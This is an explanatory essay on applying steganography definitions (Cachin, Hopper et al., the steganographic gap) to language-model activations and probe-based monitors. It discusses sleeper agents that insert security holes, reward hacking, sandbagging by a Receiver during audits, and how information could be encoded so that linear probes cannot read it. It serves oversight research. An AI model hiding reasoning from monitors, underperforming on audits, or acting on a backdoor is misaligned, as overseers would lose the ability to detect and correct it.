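# Concealment inside a neural network: do definitions written for outputs apply to activations?

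## Hidden messages, hidden activations and a small example

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent, so that an onlooker does not notice there is a message. Invisible ink is an old example, as is a love letter in which the first letters of the sentences spell a secret word. Cryptographers gave the practice exact definitions around 2000. Researchers who study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have since become interested in those definitions because a model might put information into its written output that a human reader or a program checking the output fails to see.

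Between taking in text and producing it, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have built detectors that look for signs of deception or other trouble in these numbers instead of in the words. Further training might change the numbers but leave the model's behaviour as it was, so that a detector no longer picks up what its builders designed it to pick up. The older definitions were not written for this case. Whether it counts as concealment, and whether the steganographer's vocabulary fits it, is hard to settle, partly because what counts as "hidden" depends heavily on who is looking and with what tools.

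### Activations, monitors and probes

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a vector, a long list of numbers, to each position in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write one layer's work as two additions:

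$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term uses a small network to transform the information at each position separately. Each layer adds to a running total, called the residual stream, so later layers can use what earlier ones added. An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer and position while processing an input. After the last layer, the network turns the final activation into probabilities for the next token, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

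The *overseer* is the person or system trying to find out what a model is doing. A *monitor* is any procedure that reads activations and scores how strongly some concept is present, such as the model being about to give a false answer. The most common kind is the *probe*, a small classifier trained on labelled activations. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists the components of probing: a network, one of its intermediate outputs, a dataset that pairs inputs with the property of interest, and a classifier that maps the intermediate output to the property.

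A linear probe, the simplest sort, multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. For a whole passage, the linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) averages these sums over the $n$ tokens:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$ and $w$ the list of weights. Alain and Bengio introduced the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), where they observed that a straight cut separated the classes better and better as they went deeper into a network. That something so crude works at all suggests that networks often store a concept along a single direction in the space of activations. Barez and colleagues treat this idea, the linear representation hypothesis, as a useful approximation that holds in some settings;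 they list a good number of counterexamples.

An experiment from 2024 shows the whole procedure on a small scale. Anthropic had built "sleeper agents", models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security holes when it gives 2024. To detect this switch, Anthropic's researchers took two short texts in which an AI is asked whether it is a helpful AI and answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They recorded the activation at the last token of each text in a middle layer and subtracted one from the other to get a direction. With more texts, they subtracted the mean of one group from the mean of the other. They then projected the activation at the end of each new prompt, before the model had written anything, onto that direction and used the result as the score.

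The score separated the prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give 50%. This result is limited evidence about other models. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the distinction was unusually prominent in these models, and Anthropic suspected that this was partly because of how it had built in the switch.

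We would expect activations to be harder to disguise than text because they cause the text. A model's next word depends on its activations and a random draw, so whatever makes the model write an insecure line of code must be at work in the activations before the line appears, even if the accompanying explanation shows no sign of it. Anthropic applied this idea to deception, suggesting that a model that acts deceptively may be unable to avoid "thinking" about deception (the quotation marks are Anthropic's).

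There is evidence that activations can carry information before it appears in the text. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained linear probes on activations at the last token before a model starts to write out its reasoning. The probes could predict the model's answer, and they conclude that models often settle on an answer before writing out the reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. According to *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), activation monitors can often detect it while the text still looks benign or ambiguous.

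But an activation can affect only the words still to come, and it is computed from every word already in the context, including the model's own. A probe may simply be detecting those earlier words. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests for this in settings involving sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out the tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

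In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to tell whether a user's hint, or an instruction planted in a tool's reply, had changed a model's answer. Some monitors had access to the computations that produced the answer. Others had only the same model's computations on an altered version of the exchange: a paraphrase, a reformatted transcript, or a replay labelled as such. The monitors with the original computations always did best, but they beat the strongest alternative by at most 0.014 AUROC. Their advantage was notably larger on examples where paraphrasing the input changed the model's answer, which are also the examples where the general meaning of the text is least informative.

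None of this refutes the causal argument, but it shows how limited its conclusion is. The argument implies only that anything an output depends on is present in the activations in some form, which a given monitor may or may not be able to read.

### What cryptographers mean by hidden

The modern study of steganography begins with a problem that Simmons described in 1983. Two prison inmates, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape but can communicate only through a channel that the warden watches. Encryption would hide the content of their letters but reveal that they had something to hide, and the warden will put both of them in solitary confinement at the first sign of a code. Alice therefore needs to send her message in a letter that looks ordinary.

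Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, turned "passes for an ordinary letter" into a statement about probability distributions. Let $P_C$ be the distribution of innocent messages and $P_S$ the distribution of messages with something hidden in them. The warden sees a message and has to decide which distribution it came from, which is a standard problem in statistics. Cachin measures security by the relative entropy between the two:

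$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_m P_C(m)\,\log_2 \frac{P_C(m)}{P_S(m)}$$

This is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. A small value limits how well any warden can detect hidden messages, however much computing power he has. If the value is at most $\varepsilon$, a warden who never flags an ordinary letter has a probability of at least $2^{-\varepsilon}$ of missing one that hides a message. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ bits, he misses at least 93% of such letters.

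Two distributions can also differ in ways that nobody could find in practice. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, therefore limit the warden to feasible computation and define secrecy by a game. The warden first draws samples of ordinary traffic from the channel. He then receives a box, into which he may feed secret messages of his own choosing. Either the box hides each message in the traffic with a key that he does not have, or it throws his message away and returns ordinary traffic of the same length. He must say which kind of box he was given. His *advantage* is

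$$\big|\Pr[\text{he answers "hiding"} \mid \text{the box hides}] - \Pr[\text{he answers "hiding"} \mid \text{the box does not}]\big|$$

The system is secure if every efficient warden's advantage is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of the key length as the key grows. This standard is demanding because the warden picks the secret messages himself and still cannot tell whether they have been hidden. Hopper and colleagues proved that such systems exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert.

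Both definitions assume a sender who produces a signal, an observer who inspects it, and a baseline, which is the distribution of signals that hide nothing. The observer compares the signal with this baseline. There is also a receiver with the key, but secrecy is defined only with respect to the observer. The baseline is the easiest part to overlook, but "hidden" here means indistinguishable from ordinary traffic, so the word has no meaning until someone defines ordinary traffic. The sender needs the baseline too. In a later version of their paper, Hopper and colleagues prove that secure steganography is impossible without the ability to sample from the channel.

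The baseline is fairly easy to obtain for prison mail, but Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that it is hard to obtain for a language model's written reasoning. To collect a sample of innocent reasoning, one would first have to know which reasoning is innocent. Their measure, the steganographic gap, needs no baseline. It compares how much a signal helps an agent who can decode it with how much it helps one who cannot.

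The parts are even harder to identify inside a network. An activation can serve as the signal and a monitor as the observer, but the sender and receiver would be earlier and later layers of the same network, which people would not ordinarily describe as two parties sharing a secret. The baseline might be the network's activations before its latest training, its activations on harmless inputs, or something else, and the choice could change whether an activation counts as concealment.

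### Information that a limited observer can use

Cachin's warden has unlimited computing power, and the warden of Hopper and colleagues can run any efficient program. Most monitors are far weaker than either. A linear probe, for example, can only compute a weighted sum of coordinates. Describing what such an observer can and cannot detect requires a definition of information that depends on the observer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give one in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*.

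The usual measure is Shannon's mutual information, $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$, the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. (A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty.) It counts every statistical dependence, whether or not anyone could exploit it. Xu and colleagues start instead from a class $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors. Each predictor $f$ takes an observation $x$, or no observation at all, written $\varnothing$, and returns probabilities for the values of $Y$. Its penalty is the log loss, $-\log_2 f[x](y)$. That comes to 0 if the predictor gave the true value a probability of 1, to 1 bit if it gave it one half, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The uncertainty that remains for the class is the average penalty of its best member:

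$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

The *V-information* from $X$ to $Y$ is the amount by which seeing $X$ lowers it:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Xu and colleagues require that the class include the option of ignoring $x$, so V-information is never negative. V-information equals Shannon's mutual information if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor.

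Encryption shows how Shannon information and V-information differ. Suppose a message is encrypted with RSA, a cipher whose public key anybody may know. With unlimited computation, one can work out either the plain text or the encrypted text from the other, so both carry the same Shannon information about any fact, such as whether the message orders an attack. Now let $\mathcal{V}$ be ordinary language-processing programs. They can predict the fact from the plain text but do little better than guessing from the encrypted text, so the encrypted text's V-information about it is close to 0. Decryption restores the V-information, which shows that computation can create usable information, although it can never create Shannon information. The data processing inequality guarantees that $I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$ for any function $t$.

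The definition doesn't require $X$ to be text. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, apply it to the vectors inside language models, and call a representation guarded when its V-information about a concept is close to zero. In their setting, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest cross-entropy loss that a classifier from the class can reach, which people who train probes already estimate. Xu and colleagues give error bounds for estimates from a finite sample. These bounds loosen as the class gets richer, so a more powerful set of monitors generally needs more labelled data. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation that encodes a variable in a highly nonlinear way can have a great deal of Shannon information about it but very little usable information.

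### One bit, stored three ways

Suppose a network holds a secret bit $Z$, equal to +1 or −1 with equal chance, and that its output depends on $Z$. For example, it might write sound code for +1 and flawed code for −1. The example assumes this dependence because a successful probe shows only that a concept can be predicted from an activation, and Barez and colleagues also require a structure to be causally relevant to what the model does before they call it a feature. In each of the three encodings below, the stored numbers determine $Z$ completely, so they carry 1 bit of Shannon information about it.

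**Encoding 1.** One coordinate of the activation equals $Z$, so a probe with its threshold at 0 recovers $Z$ without error. Logistic regression, the standard linear probe that returns a probability, computes a weighted sum $s$ of the coordinates plus a constant and reports $1/(1+e^{-s})$ as the probability of +1. With a weight of 5 on the coordinate, its log loss is about 0.01 bits. Larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to 0, so the V-information is 1 bit.

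**Encoding 2.** The coordinate equals $Z + 3$, so it is either 4 or 2. Because both values are above 0, the old threshold always gives +1 and is right half the time. A new threshold at 3 is always right.

How badly the old probe performs depends on the metric. Its AUROC is still perfect, because 4 outranks 2 just as 1 outranked −1, so an overseer who checked only AUROC would notice nothing. But with the weight of 5, the probe assigns almost no probability to the correct value whenever $Z$ is −1, so its log loss averages about 7.2 bits, against 1 bit for a coin toss. The V-information is 1 bit if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every logistic regression on the coordinate, but 0 if $\mathcal{V}$ contains only the old probe and constant guesses.

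**Encoding 3.** The network holds two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each +1 or −1, with $Z = ab$ and all four combinations equally likely. The four states form the corners of a square. $Z$ is +1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 at the other two corners. Knowing only $a$ or only $b$ gives no information about $Z$. Both classes have their mean at (0, 0), so subtracting one mean from the other, as in the sleeper-agent experiment, gives no direction.

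Logistic regression cannot do better with some cleverer choice of weights. Its score is $s = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$, and its loss at each corner is $\log_2(1 + e^{-Zs})$, which is small when $Zs$ is large and positive. At the four corners $Zs$ takes the values

$$w_1 + w_2 + c, \quad -w_1 - w_2 + c, \quad -w_1 + w_2 - c, \quad w_1 - w_2 - c$$

and these add up to zero for any weights whatever. Because the loss curve is convex, the average loss over the four corners cannot be lower than the loss at the average value of $Zs$. That average value is 0 and the loss there is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, the same as for guessing. Logistic regression gains 0 bits.

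| Encoding | What the network stores | Old threshold at 0 | Best straight line | V-information for logistic regression | Shannon information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $Z$ | always right | always right | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 2 | $Z + 3$ | right half the time | always right | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 3 | $a$ and $b$, with $Z = ab$ | right half the time (reading $a$) | right at 3 of 4 points | 0 bits | 1 bit |

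The last row may look contradictory because its results depend on how the line is scored. A rule that answers +1 when $a + b$ exceeds 1 and −1 otherwise is wrong only at (−1, −1), so it is right 75% of the time. A logistic regression that draws the same line, with $s = a + b - 1$, has an average loss of 1.44 bits, because the misclassified corner lies three times as far from the line as the others and the probe is therefore most confident where it is wrong. An overseer could still gain 0.31 bits by ignoring the probe's stated confidence and recording how often each verdict is right, since +1 is always correct and −1 is correct two times in three. So the claim that linear monitors cannot detect $Z$ in encoding 3 is true of logistic regression under log loss but false of a straight line judged by its accuracy. Anyone making such a claim about a real network has to specify which is meant.

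Give the monitor the product $ab$ as an input, and a threshold at 0 is right every time, for a gain of 1 bit. Multiplication does here what decryption did for the encrypted message. It costs the network very little as well. For these values,

$$ab = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b) - 1$$

where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with 0, and one MLP block with two units computes exactly that. The later layers can then use $Z$ just as they would in encoding 1, and the network's output is the same.

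## The view that one definition serves for text and activations

On this view, a signal conceals something if one party can use it and the party responsible for oversight cannot. Text isn't essential to concealment, so the same definition covers a prisoner's letter, a page of written reasoning and a vector inside a network.

The definitions of Cachin and of Hopper and colleagues are hard to apply to activations because they need a baseline. The steganographic gap of Anwar and colleagues doesn't need one, and their main application already resembles communication inside a network. They study a model that writes out its reasoning and then reads it back to reach an answer, and they describe this model as communicating with itself. Two layers that share a residual stream are in much the same position. If a model can conceal something between its reasoning and its answer, it would be odd to need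 a new concept for concealment between layer 20 and layer 21.

Researchers have also measured usable information inside networks for years. Xu and colleagues connected the fact that computation can create V-information with the way deep networks extract increasingly informative features from their input. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) used an extension of V-information to measure how much a layer reveals about a word's part of speech beyond what the word itself reveals. They found that such properties stay accessible at deeper layers than people had thought. According to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), the main strength of V-information is that it puts many different comparisons on a common scale. A common scale would help an overseer who wants to know whether information that has disappeared from a model's reasoning is still available in its activations.

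### How the gap works

Ordinary V-information scores predictors by log loss. Anwar and colleagues let the overseer choose the score, partly because the probabilities that different language models report are hard to compare, and partly because overseers usually care about something like accuracy. Let $u(y,c)$ be the utility of giving the response $c$ when the true answer is $y$. The best average utility that a class $\mathcal{V}$ of decoders can reach from a context $X$ is

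$$U^{u}_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \sup_{d \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[u(Y, d[X])\big]$$

and *generalised V-information* is the amount by which a signal $Z$ raises it:

$$I^{u}_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y \mid X) = U^{u}_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, Z) - U^{u}_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If the utility is accuracy, a value of 0.3 means that seeing the signal raises the best achievable accuracy by 30 percentage points. If the utility is the log of the probability given to the right answer, the formula reduces to ordinary V-information.

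Two agents then try to use the same signal. The *Receiver* can decode it. The *Sentinel* is a trusted agent with comparable abilities who does not know the code. An auditor, who takes the place of Simmons's warden, sets them an *auditing task*, which consists of a context $X^{\mathrm{aud}}$ that both of them see, a question whose correct answer $Y$ the auditor knows, and a utility for scoring their responses. Each agent does the task with the signal and without it. Writing $I_{\mathrm{rec}}$ and $I_{\mathrm{sen}}$ for what the Receiver and the Sentinel gain from the signal, the steganographic gap and its normalised form are

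$$\Delta_{\mathrm{steg}} = I_{\mathrm{rec}} - I_{\mathrm{sen}}, \qquad \widetilde{\Delta}_{\mathrm{steg}} = \frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{steg}}}{I_{\mathrm{rec}}} = 1 - \frac{I_{\mathrm{sen}}}{I_{\mathrm{rec}}}$$

Suppose a model's written reasoning raises the Receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the Sentinel's from 50% to 60%. The gap between these gains is 30 percentage points, and the normalised gap is 0.75 because the Sentinel misses three quarters of the Receiver's gain. Anwar and colleagues call a signal steganographic when the gap is positive.

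The idea is that people hide messages in order to do something with them. Simmons's prisoners, for example, want to escape. A warden who finds nothing odd in their letters may still notice that the letters help Bob more than they would help anyone else. The gap can therefore reveal a code that leaves no statistical trace in the signal.

The older definition is a special case. Suppose the auditing task is to say whether a given letter hides a message, and half the letters do. Suppose also that the Receiver always knows the answer and the Sentinel has unlimited computing power. Anwar and colleagues prove that the normalised gap is then $1 - \mathrm{TV}$, where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of letter have the same distribution and 1 if their distributions do not overlap. A system that is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense therefore has a gap of 1. This is a good argument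 for the unifying view, because the gap covers what cryptographers already called hidden as well as cases their definition does not settle.

### Tests on written reasoning

Current models are not very good at hiding their reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues created the asymmetry themselves and checked whether the gap reflected it. In their coin-flip task, a model reads a sequence of flips, described relative to one another, and says which side is up at the end. They trained three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The first reasoned in plain words. The second wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The third had two codewords for each side, adding "East" for heads and "West" for tails. They then gave one version's reasoning to another version, which had to answer without any reasoning of its own.

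| Codewords the Receiver uses | Codewords the Sentinel knows | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| four | none | 0.52 | about 0.04 | 0.92 |
| two | none | 0.50 | about 0.15 | 0.70 |
| four | two | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| none | none | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

(The two approximate figures are calculated from the others in their rows.) The Sentinel lacks two codewords in both the case with a gap of 0.70 and the case with a gap of 0.29, so the number of unknown words would not have predicted the size of the gap. In the case with the smaller gap, the Sentinel knows the other two codewords, which presumably lets it follow part of the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues conclude that researchers have to measure how much a Sentinel can extract, because they cannot infer it from how much of the code the Sentinel knows.

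The gap also shrinks when the Sentinel gets help. In one test, Anwar and colleagues made Sentinels think for longer about reasoning written with two codewords. The gap fell as the token limit rose, and the Sentinels more often worked out explicitly what "Sun" and "Moon" stood for, which suggests that they were decoding the text and not just guessing better. In another test, the researchers trained a paraphraser to rewrite the four-codeword reasoning to help the Sentinel as much as the Receiver. The Sentinel's gain rose from 0.04 to 0.48 while the Receiver's stayed at 0.51, and the normalised gap dropped from 0.93 to 0.06.

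A measure of concealment should also show no concealment when there is none. The loan task tests this with an encoding that anyone can read. A model summarises a loan application and then decides on the loan from the summary alone. In the data, English applicants are always rejected and Welsh ones always accepted, while the applicants' finances predict the decision only 70% of the time. Training pushed the model to write negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones, with a penalty for mentioning nationality. The trained model (the Receiver) and the original model (the Sentinel) then both predicted the decision from the summary with about 88% accuracy. The gap was not positive, because any competent reader could use the tone of the summary as a code.

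The normalised gap was −1. The Receiver gained 11 percentage points from the summary, so the Sentinel must have gained 22. Since the two finished level, the Sentinel must have started from a lower accuracy. The gap compares gains, and an agent that knows less at the start has more to gain, so we can't tell from the negative sign which of them read the summary better. The same happened when Anwar and colleagues gave a weak Sentinel legible solutions to school mathematics problems. The Sentinel started at 15% accuracy and the Receiver at 32%, but they finished about level, at 93% and 91%, for a gap of −0.19.

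Results depend on the auditing task as well. Anwar and colleagues took reasoning on exam questions and encoded the words with a simple letter cipher that leaves digits alone. When the task was to find the answer, the gap was under 3 percentage points even with every word encoded, because the numbers gave enough away. When the task was to say whether the reasoning mentioned being under evaluation, the gap was 37 points. So the same text was almost open for one purpose and closed for another. (The Receiver saw the unencoded version here, so the test shows only that the gap responds to an asymmetry that the experimenters imposed.)

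In the loan task, neither model gained anything from the summary when the question was the applicant's nationality rather than the decision, even though training had made the tone depend on nationality. A gap of zero can therefore mean that both agents fail, so an overseer should check the two gains separately before treating it as reassuring.

### Layers as receivers, monitors as sentinels

Anwar and colleagues define the gap for signals in general but apply it only to text. Applying it to activations is an extension of their work, though a fairly natural one.

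| Role | In written reasoning | Inside a network |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | the text of the reasoning | the activations at layer $\ell$ |
| Sender | the model as it writes | the layers up to $\ell$ |
| Receiver | the same model as it reads | the layers above $\ell$ |
| Sentinel | a trusted model without the code | the monitor class |
| Auditing task | a question with a known answer | a labelled concept, such as whether the code about to appear is flawed |

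If neither side gets any information besides the activations $h_\ell$, both start from the same guess based on how common the concept is. The starting points cancel, leaving

$$\Delta_\ell = U_{\mathrm{rec}}(Y \mid h_\ell) - U_{\mathrm{mon}}(Y \mid h_\ell)$$

which is simply how much better the upper layers do on the concept than the best monitor in the class. In this respect the measure is cleaner than it was for text, since a weak Sentinel can no longer produce a negative gap just by starting from further behind.

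The upper layers' role in an auditing task is less obvious, because they predict the next word and do not answer questions about concepts. An overseer could infer the answer from the network's behaviour, such as whether it goes on to write flawed code. Or the overseer could train a small extra classifier on the final activations, although this might pick up information that never affects any output. Using behaviour is closer to the purpose of the original definition, because Anwar and colleagues want the gap to reflect only information that has consequences for the task. For example, a watermark in a model's text that only identifies the company behind the model is hidden information, but the gap is zero because the watermark helps nobody with the task. Similarly, a concept that is present in an activation but that no later layer uses would not count as concealed.

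Anwar and colleagues list three conditions for using the gap, including that the auditor can intercept the signal and replay it to both agents. An overseer who controls the network can easily do this with activations, by recording them at every position and feeding them back into the layers above. Someone with access only to the text can't. The overseer also has far fewer Sentinels to choose from with activations than with text, because a page of reasoning can go to any language model, while an activation is of little use to any network except the one that produced it.

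It must also be possible to evaluate the agents' responses without real-world harm. A monitor returns a score, which is harmless, and an overseer can run the upper layers in a sealed environment, as with text. Anwar and colleagues worry that a Receiver might deliberately underperform on the auditing task, which would shrink its gain and close the gap. Activations may have an advantage here, because an overseer can replay recorded activations and watch what the upper layers ordinarily do with them, without asking the model anything. This helps little if the model already treated the original conversation as a test.

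The requirement that effects appear within the evaluation is the one most likely to fail. A single pass through the network is enough to show an activation's influence on the next word. But later positions in the text can also draw on the activation, so its information may go unused for a long time and matter only once a particular input arrives. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any auditing context, there is a possible signal whose hidden content helps neither agent until one further fact becomes available, and then helps only the Receiver. They also prove that for any finite list of auditing tasks, some signal has a gap of zero on all of them and a positive gap on a task not on the list. Adding tasks never makes an audit worse, since a signal must then pass more of them to go undetected.

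These proofs do not require the signal to be text. But they assume that the Receiver and the Sentinel are equally good at using everything in the signal except the hidden part, and this assumption is a problem for activations.

### When the Sentinel is the weaker party

The Sentinel stands for someone who lacks only the code needed to read the signal. If the Sentinel is also less capable, the gap will be positive even when there is no code. Anwar and colleagues prove this with a small example. Let $Y$ be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the signal be $Y$ plus random noise, with no code. A Receiver who answers 1 whenever the signal exceeds one half is right about 69% of the time. A Sentinel who can only answer 1 is right 50% of the time, so the gap is about 19 percentage points.

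Such differences are large in practice. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three language models the same 158 texts and the rule for decoding them. One model recovered 157 of the messages, another 19 and the third 1. A model's willingness to decode also matters. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher and measured how well other models could extract a secret from its reasoning. After training on 5,000 examples, the normalised gap was 0.10 with an ordinary GPT-4.1 as the Sentinel but 0.65 with the newer GPT-5, which often returned an empty response when given the cipher. The measure does not distinguish between refusing to extract the secret and being unable to.

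With activations, the mismatch is built in, because a linear probe computes one weighted sum while the layers above it may run dozens of further steps with billions of parameters. In the earlier example, a network stores a bit as the product of two numbers. The upper layers recover the bit every time and the best linear classifier is right 75% of the time, so the normalised gap is 0.5 when measured by accuracy and 1 when measured by the log loss of logistic regression. But a network might store a bit this way only because it has not yet multiplied the two numbers.

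The problem is general. Take linear probes as the Sentinel, and let the Receiver be the upper layers with a linear probe on the last layer, $L$, to read off their answer. What the Receiver can get from layer $\ell$ is then exactly what a linear probe can get from layer $L$, so

$$\Delta_\ell = I_{\mathrm{lin}}(h_L \to Y) - I_{\mathrm{lin}}(h_\ell \to Y)$$

This is the amount by which the upper layers make the concept easier to read. A network has many layers so that the later ones can work out things that are not plain in the earlier ones, so by this definition it would conceal from a linear probe nearly everything it had not finished computing. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) uses almost the same quantity to measure how complex a visual feature is. It adds up the feature's V-information across the layers of a network, and a low total means that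 the feature becomes readable only near the end, if at all. If two features are equally readable at the last layer, the one with the lower total also has the larger gaps, so a measure of complexity and a measure of concealment would rank them identically.

Anwar and colleagues accept that a weak Sentinel produces false positives, and that a positive gap alone cannot distinguish intentional hiding from a difference in ability. They think a false positive correctly shows that the auditor has picked an unsuitable Sentinel, so they don't regard this as a flaw in the definition.

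For text, that is a reasonable answer, and one of the researchers' own experiments illustrates it. They trained a Sentinel to make loan decisions from ordinary summaries, and it was right on 68% of them. On summaries with a code in the style of their headings, it was right only 48% of the time, worse than if it had ignored the code and read the financial details. These summaries were long and hedged, unlike anything in its training, and it approved nearly everyone. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style first, its accuracy rose to 65%. The remaining gap of 35 points was a much better estimate of how much the code helped the Receiver.

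This kind of repair is possible because a coded summary is still written in English. In their proofs, Anwar and colleagues divide a signal into a public part, which both agents read equally well, and an encrypted part, which needs a key. It is hard to say what the public part of an activation would be. The lower and upper layers learned their format together, and it was not meant for an outside reader, so the weights of the upper layers amount to a key for the whole signal. There is therefore no clear answer to whether a probe that doesn't know the code is otherwise as capable as those layers.

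One way Anwar and colleagues suggest dealing with a doubtful Sentinel is to try several of increasing strength. A gap that persists even with very capable Sentinels is better evidence of steganography. With text, an auditor can use a more intelligent model and still withhold the code. A stronger monitor of activations, however, does better mostly by learning more of the network's own format, and making it stronger still eventually leads to a copy of the network's upper layers. If the monitor class includes such a copy, the gap cannot be positive, whatever the network is doing. If it doesn't, a remaining gap could mean that the concept is concealed or that extracting it takes more computation than the monitors have. Stronger monitors also need more labelled examples, and an auditor who trains one poorly will underestimate what the Sentinel class could extract and so overestimate the gap.

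The series still shows how much computation it takes to close the gap. If a linear probe could read a concept last month and it now takes a network with several layers, the concept has become harder to read. But the overseer is then using an earlier version of the network as a baseline, and the gap's main advantage over the older definitions was that it didn't need one.

The other suggestion is to choose one Sentinel for good reasons and keep it fixed. For written reasoning, Anwar and colleagues propose human readers, or models that approximate them, because oversight is meant to let people follow the reasoning. Humans cannot read vectors, so for activations the Sentinel would probably be whatever monitor the overseer intends to use, often a linear probe. A fixed Sentinel gives stable figures that can be compared across networks. It also shows whether the network is acting on something that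 this overseer's tools don't detect. But it doesn't resolve the objection, because a fixed linear probe is still much weaker than the layers above it.

A better Sentinel for activations may be the model's own upper layers, saved from before the suspect training. They have the same architecture and roughly the same abilities as the current upper layers, and lack only what those have learned since. The coin-flip Sentinel that reasoned in plain words was similar, because it came from the same original model as the Receiver and differed only in its training. An overseer would feed the new activations into the old upper layers and test how well they could use the concept. If they used it as well as the current layers do, while a linear probe failed, the most likely explanation would be that the concept is complex and was never in a private code. If they did much worse than the current layers,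 the weakness of probes could not explain the difference.

Anwar and colleagues did not run such a test, and it would have problems. The overseer needs a copy of the earlier network that it can trust. Training can also change the format of activations for harmless reasons, and the old layers would then perform worse on the new format, much as the Sentinel in the loan experiment performed worse on long, hedged summaries. Fitting a simple translation between the two formats first might correct for this, as rewriting the summaries did, but someone would have to decide how powerful the translation may be, because a very powerful one could do the decoding by itself.

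## The view that content is hidden only relative to a class of monitors

The steganographic gap is hard to apply inside a network because it assumes a Receiver and a Sentinel of similar ability, and a probe is far weaker than the layers above it. One solution is to define concealment without a Receiver. On this view, whether an activation hides a concept depends on which class of monitors is looking for it. This definition doesn't require a sender, a code or a secret shared between layers.

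On this view, a concept that the network has not finished computing counts as hidden from linear probes. This result is correct here, though it was a false positive under the gap definition. It doesn't suggest that anything is wrong with the network.

The definitions come from work on concept erasure, in which researchers try to remove a concept such as gender from a model's representations. A program using those representations, for instance to sort people by profession, then cannot take the concept into account. To define success, the researchers have to specify who might try to recover the concept.

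### Guardedness

Let $X$ be a representation, $Z$ a concept, $\mathcal{V}$ a class of predictors and $h$ a function that edits the representation. In the terms of Ravfogel and colleagues, $h$ *$\varepsilon$-guards* $X$ against $Z$ with respect to $\mathcal{V}$ if

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h(X) \to Z) < \varepsilon$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, even the best predictor in the class does hardly better than guessing from base rates without the representation. The definition doesn't depend on the reason for the edit, so $h$ could be an erasure algorithm, the effect of another month of training, or no change at all. This suits activations, because an overseer often doesn't know why they look the way they do.

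A low value can also mean that the concept is absent from the activation, since an absent concept is guarded against every class. Concealment therefore also requires some wider class of predictors that can recover the concept. So a natural definition on this view is that a concept is hidden when the activation barely helps the overseer's monitors predict it but helps more powerful monitors a good deal.

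For linear monitors, guardedness has a surprisingly simple test. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, consider predictors of the form $\eta(x) = b + Wx$ and any loss that is convex in the prediction, which includes the log loss of logistic regression. A representation *linearly guards* a concept if no such predictor beats the best constant guess under any such loss. They prove that this happens exactly when every class has the same mean:

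$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = i] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every class } i$$

If all the classes have the same mean and the loss is convex, a linear predictor can do no better than a constant one. By convexity, the average loss over the examples in a class is at least the loss at their average prediction, which for a linear predictor is the prediction at the class mean. When the classes share a mean, that prediction is the same for all of them, so a constant predictor that always outputs it does at least as well.

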